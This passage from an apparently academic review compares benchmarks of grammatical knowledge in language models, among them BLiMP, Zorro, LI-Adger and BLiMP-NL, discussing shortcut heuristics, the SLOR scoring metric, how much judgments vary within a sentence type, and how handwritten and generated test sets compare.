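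One argument that Zorro is the weaker test relies on a mistake. The paper's text says the five-word model scores 78.91% on Zorro, and contrasts this with about 60% on BLiMP for a similar model trained on three billion words of news. But in the paper's tables, 78.91% is BabyBERTa's score, and the five-word model scores 63.44%. That is close to the news model's score on BLiMP, so this comparison doesn't show that Zorro is easier. The rules' scores still do, because they are almost ten points higher on Zorro than on BLiMP.

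### Do the rules describe what models do?

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues claim only that nobody can easily rule out that models follow their rules. For many of the rules, BLiMP's own patterns provide a way to check.

In the pattern that includes the pair about Brett and the waiters, always choosing the sentence that contains the letters *wh* scores 100%. BLiMP also has a companion pattern in which the sentence has no gap, so *that* is right and *what* is wrong, as in *Brett knew that many waiters find mice*. There, always choosing the sentence without *wh* scores 99.95%. These rules contradict each other. Someone who knows which pattern a sentence comes from can switch between them, but a language model isn't told the pattern. A model that simply preferred *that* to *what* would do well on one pattern and badly on the other.

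Both models usually chose *that*, even when *what* was right. BabyBERTa scored 90.9% when *that* was right and 29.1% when *what* was right, an average of 60%. The five-word model scored 77.2% and 22.7%, an average of almost 50%. Warstadt and colleagues had seen the same result in their models and gave it as a reason not to draw conclusions from one pattern alone. The remedy is to require success in both directions, as Hu and colleagues did for agreement. BLiMP contains the sentences needed for this comparison, but an overall average hides the result.

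The next table also compares where the rules succeed with where a model does. It gives the rules' average score in each of four BLiMP groups, alongside the scores of GPT-2 and of individual people.

| Group | Hand-written rules | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Any* and *ever* | 99.6% | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | 98.5% | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| Reflexives (agreement) | 77.0% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
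| Subject–verb agreement | 59.4% | 86.4% | 90.9% |

GPT-2 can't have been following the rules, because it did worst where they were nearly perfect and did well where they did badly. This is unsurprising for rules about position, since nothing in ordinary text would teach a model to prefer sentences whose third-last word is *the*.

One more plausible shortcut is to match the verb to the first noun. A model could pass all of BLiMP's agreement patterns this way, because the subject is always the first noun. Marvin and Linzen's set includes sentences that block this strategy, such as *The bankers knew the officer smiles*. Their LSTM got 99% of these right, so it wasn't relying on the first noun, but it scored only 50% on sentences like *The farmer that the parents love swims*. A test set needs both kinds of sentence to show this difference, and psycholinguists build the same sort of contrast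 into a single item.

A high score on BLiMP therefore doesn't prove grammatical knowledge, but the critique doesn't show that models get their scores from these particular tricks. The five-word models are the better evidence because they learned from text without seeing the answers. Even when trained on three billion words, a five-word model scored only 61.2% on BLiMP, more than 20 points below GPT-2. Much of GPT-2's score must come from something a five-word window doesn't capture.

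### Eight sentences of each kind

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a different kind of test, the LI-Adger set, which combines two collections by Jon Sprouse and colleagues. One has 300 types of sentence from articles published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010, and the other has 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each of these 519 types has eight sentences with the same structure but different words, all written by hand to make sense.

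This answers part of Linzen's objection to using examples from linguistics articles, because an incidental feature of the words is unlikely to help a model eight times. It also covers 255 contrasts, compared with 67 in BLiMP.

The human data are finer too. BLiMP's judges had to pick one sentence of two, whereas people rated these sentences one at a time, giving each a number for how acceptable it was. The researchers then converted the numbers to standard deviations above or below each person's average. Some examples are:

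| Sentence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| John tried to win. | 1.45 |
| John tried himself to win. | −0.87 |
| It seems that Melissa is happy. | 1.00 |
| Melissa seems that is happy. | −1.14 |
| Sarah counted the change accurately. | 1.23 |
| Sarah accurately counted the change. | 1.21 |

The last two sentences show why graded ratings are useful. The set labels *Sarah accurately counted the change* as unacceptable, but people rated it almost as highly as its partner. A test that only counted correct choices would penalize a model for having no clear preference here, even though people don't have one either.

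Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 pairs and tested BabyBERTa and several larger models. All of them fell further short of people than models do on BLiMP. As a baseline, they used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, with a score called the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR). For a sentence *s* of *n* words,

SLOR(s) = (log p(s) − log f(s)) / n,

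where p(s) is the probability the model gives to the sentence and f(s) is what you get by multiplying the general frequencies of its words. Subtracting log f(s) keeps a sentence from scoring badly just because its words are rare, and dividing by *n* does the same for long sentences.

With this score, the trigram model did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and came close to a version of RoBERTa trained on ten million words. A three-word window can't represent clauses, so the result casts doubt on what the small neural models had learned. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the trigram model learned from 100 million words, ten times as many as RoBERTa and about twenty times as many as the original BabyBERTa. It also benefited from a correction for word frequency that wasn't applied to the neural models' scores.

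### Do a model's judgments depend on the words?

If a judgment reflects grammar, it should stay much the same when only the words change. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues could also test this because they had eight sentences of each type. They put all the scores on a common scale and measured how much the scores varied within each group of eight.

| Judge | Average variation within a sentence type (standard deviations) |
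|---|---|
| People | 0.288 |
| Trigram model, plain probability | 0.331 |
| BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia | 0.451 |
| Other neural models | 0.518 to 0.554 |
| Trigram model, SLOR | 0.599 |

The neural models' judgments varied about one and a half to two times as much as people's. This fits with Marvin and Linzen's findings for *is* and *swims*. Larger models and those with more training varied more.

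But the trigram model comes closest to people with one scoring method and is furthest from them with the other. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues conclude that no single positive result is enough. Sentence length probably explains the reversal. The plain probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length, and the eight sentences of one type have similar lengths. Differences between types are then so large that, on a common scale, differences within a type look small. SLOR removes the effect of length, so the differences within a type look larger. The measure therefore partly reflects how a model's scores are spread over the whole set, and the comparison with people would be more convincing if every model had been scored both ways.

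Human ratings also have an advantage over model scores. Each sentence's rating is averaged over many participants, which cancels much of the variation between individuals, while a model's score comes from a single network.

### Does odd meaning cancel out?

Another complaint about templates is that they produce nonsense. Warstadt and colleagues, who give the example *Sam ran around some glaciers*, reply that both sentences in a pair will be equally odd, so the oddness can't explain why a model prefers one of them.

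The argument is simple arithmetic. Suppose the good sentence would have a log-probability of G and the bad one of B if both made sense, and that the odd meaning lowers each by *m*. The difference is then

(G − m) − (B − m) = G − B,

and the oddness disappears. This works if *m* is the same for both sentences, which is a reasonable assumption for *These casseroles disgust Kayla* and *These casseroles disgusts Kayla*. Whatever it means for a casserole to disgust someone, it means the same in both. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite a recent argument along these lines by Hu and others. On that view, the probability of a sentence depends above all on its meaning, and pairs with the same meaning are useful because they neutralize it.

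The reply is weaker for pairs with different content words. *Disturbing* and *boasting* describe different events, and a model may assign a higher probability to one of them for Rose for reasons unrelated to whether the verb takes an object. The same is true of *bound* and *unable* in *There was bound to be a fish escaping*. In such pairs *m* has two values, and the score includes the difference between them.

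Even when both sentences in a pair mean the same thing, a strange meaning may make the grammar harder to track. Warstadt and colleagues found that accuracy changed with how improbable the sentences were, though much less for GPT-2 than for the other models. If the oddness of the two sentences cancelled out completely, this effect should be small. Rare words and unusual structures also make sentences improbable, though, so the effect can't all be due to meaning. Sprouse and colleagues reported in 2018 that implausible meanings can affect people's judgments too, even when people only have to choose between two sentences.

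The reply therefore seems right for agreement but doubtful for argument structure, and it probably holds better for strong models than for weak ones. A direct test would compare accuracy when the same templates are filled with sensible combinations of words and with absurd ones. Gulordava and colleagues came close to this with their absurd sentences, and the modest drop in their networks' scores suggests that oddness affects accuracy but doesn't ruin the test.

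### Where BLiMP scores stand

Graichen and colleagues reviewed research up to July 2025 and collected BLiMP results from 25 papers. The average score was 72%, but this includes many small models with little training. The best model matched or beat individual people in seven of the eleven groups of patterns they compared. Only eight of 368 group scores were no better than guessing.

Models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters have improved quickly. Bazin and colleagues report best scores of 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million, both from BabyLM, an annual competition that limits the amount of training text. On PoSH-Bench, a newer set that tests rules children have little chance to learn from examples, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored only 65%. Some of that drop is due to the model, since a similar GPT-2 scored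 75% on BLiMP even with 100 million words.

Whether 86% counts as human-level depends on the baseline. It is under three points below the 88.6% for individual judges and about ten below the 96.4% for the majority. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the majority figure may be the fairer one. It better reflects what English speakers know, because a majority vote removes most of the careless mistakes that individual judges make. The individual figure is still the better baseline for how a typical person performs on the task.

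Larger models have gained surprisingly little on BLiMP when scored by sentence probability. The four sizes of GPT-2 all scored about 84% in 2020, although the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Ide and colleagues found that Qwen2 and the base version of Llama 3 scored about 80%. Those models are much better than GPT-2 at almost everything else, so some of the remaining errors may come from the pairs or the scoring. Wrongly labeled pairs keep the highest achievable score below 100%, and differences in length might too. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair have the same number of vocabulary items but not always the same number of tokens, so Kumon and Yanaka used only the pairs with equal numbers of tokens.

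### The same models on both kinds of set

If handwritten and generated sets measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. They do at the extremes. In 2020, a version of GPT-2 scored highest and 5-gram models scored lowest on both the suites by Hu and colleagues and BLiMP. But almost any test of English would separate GPT-2 from a model that uses only five words at a time. The order among good models is harder to establish. GPT-2-XL, the best model on the suites, did slightly worse on BLiMP than the next size down.

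In Kumon and Yanaka's experiment, strengthening the attention heads had similar effects on BLiMP and on SyntaxGym. On BLiMP, subject–verb agreement improved only in sentences with a distracting noun. At least that model therefore seems to use some of the same mechanisms for both sets.

The most controlled evidence comes from Dutch. Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025), in *BLiMP-NL*, wrote ten pairs by hand for each of 84 patterns, then used them as examples for GPT-3.5 to generate 90 more per pattern. They checked every generated pair and corrected many. All twelve neural models they tested did slightly better on the generated pairs, by 3.2 percentage points for one model and by less than two for the rest.

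These differences are small, and Suijkerbuijk and colleagues found none of them statistically significant, with z-scores below 0.6. But with 840 handwritten and 7,560 generated pairs, a gap of 3.2 points should give a z-score above 2. They may have counted the 84 patterns instead of the pairs, which would be more cautious because pairs from one pattern resemble each other.

This is encouraging, and very different from the large drops that Shivagunde and colleagues found when they used GPT-3 to enlarge Ettinger's sets. Careful checking probably explains part of the difference, as does the type of test, since a Dutch model only had to prefer one sentence of a pair, not guess a particular word. However, the generated pairs closely followed the handwritten ones in length and structure, so they only weakly test whether results carry over. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues also didn't report whether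 the two sets ranked the models in the same order. So far, the evidence supports using either kind of set to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models that are close together.

### A middle course, and other languages

BLiMP-NL also shows that a large set can keep some of the strengths of an experiment. The critical words are the same in both sentences of a pair, as in many of the suites by Hu and colleagues. In each of the experiments on the handwritten pairs, at least 30 people read the sentences one word at a time and rated each sentence on a seven-point scale.

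According to Dutch textbooks, a single pronoun determines whether certain sentences with parasitic gaps are grammatical, but readers rated the two versions almost equally. Asking readers to choose between the versions might have hidden this problem. The models also did worst on these sentences. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues recommend leaving them out, along with two groups of patterns that a 5-gram model handles well and two that nearly every model gets right. Researchers need both the ratings and the 5-gram baseline to make such decisions.

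Sixteen of BLiMP-NL's 22 topics have no counterpart in BLiMP, because Dutch has rules that English lacks. Researchers who adapt BLiMP to other languages have to choose between covering more of a language's grammar and covering more languages. Handwritten sets for Japanese and Indonesian average about ten pairs per topic. The automatically generated MultiBLiMP (2025) covers 101 languages but tests only agreement. No program yet produces good garden-path sentences in a hundred languages, so for most languages the available tests cover a small part of the grammar.

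The table compares six of the main sets.

| Set | Source of the sentences | Size per construction | Scoring rule | Human data | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suites by Hu and colleagues | Adapted by hand, mostly from earlier model studies | Usually 20 to 30 items | Inequalities between critical regions | Maze reading times for 16 adapted suites | Wide margins of error for each construction |
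| Benchmark by Huang and colleagues | Written by hand or taken from experiments | 24 items for each garden path, 18 for agreement | Predicted slowdown against measured slowdown | Reading times from 2,000 people | Few constructions |
| Marvin and Linzen | Templates based on human experiments | 280 to 44,800 sentences | Higher probability for the good sentence | Choices between paired sentences | Fewer than 200 words, and misleading word pairs in the tests of *ever* |
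| BLiMP (Warstadt and colleagues) | Templates with more than 3,000 words | 1,000 pairs | Higher probability for the good sentence | Twenty judges for five pairs per pattern | Odd meanings, and patterns that simple rules can solve |
| LI-Adger (Vázquez Martínez and colleagues) | Written by hand from a journal and a textbook | Eight sentences of each type | Choice within pairs, or match with ratings | Graded ratings of the sentences | Not sorted by grammatical topic |
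| BLiMP-NL (Suijkerbuijk and colleagues) | Ten pairs by hand and 90 from GPT-3.5, all checked | 100 pairs | Higher probability for the good sentence | Ratings and reading times for nine pairs per pattern | Little variety within a pattern |
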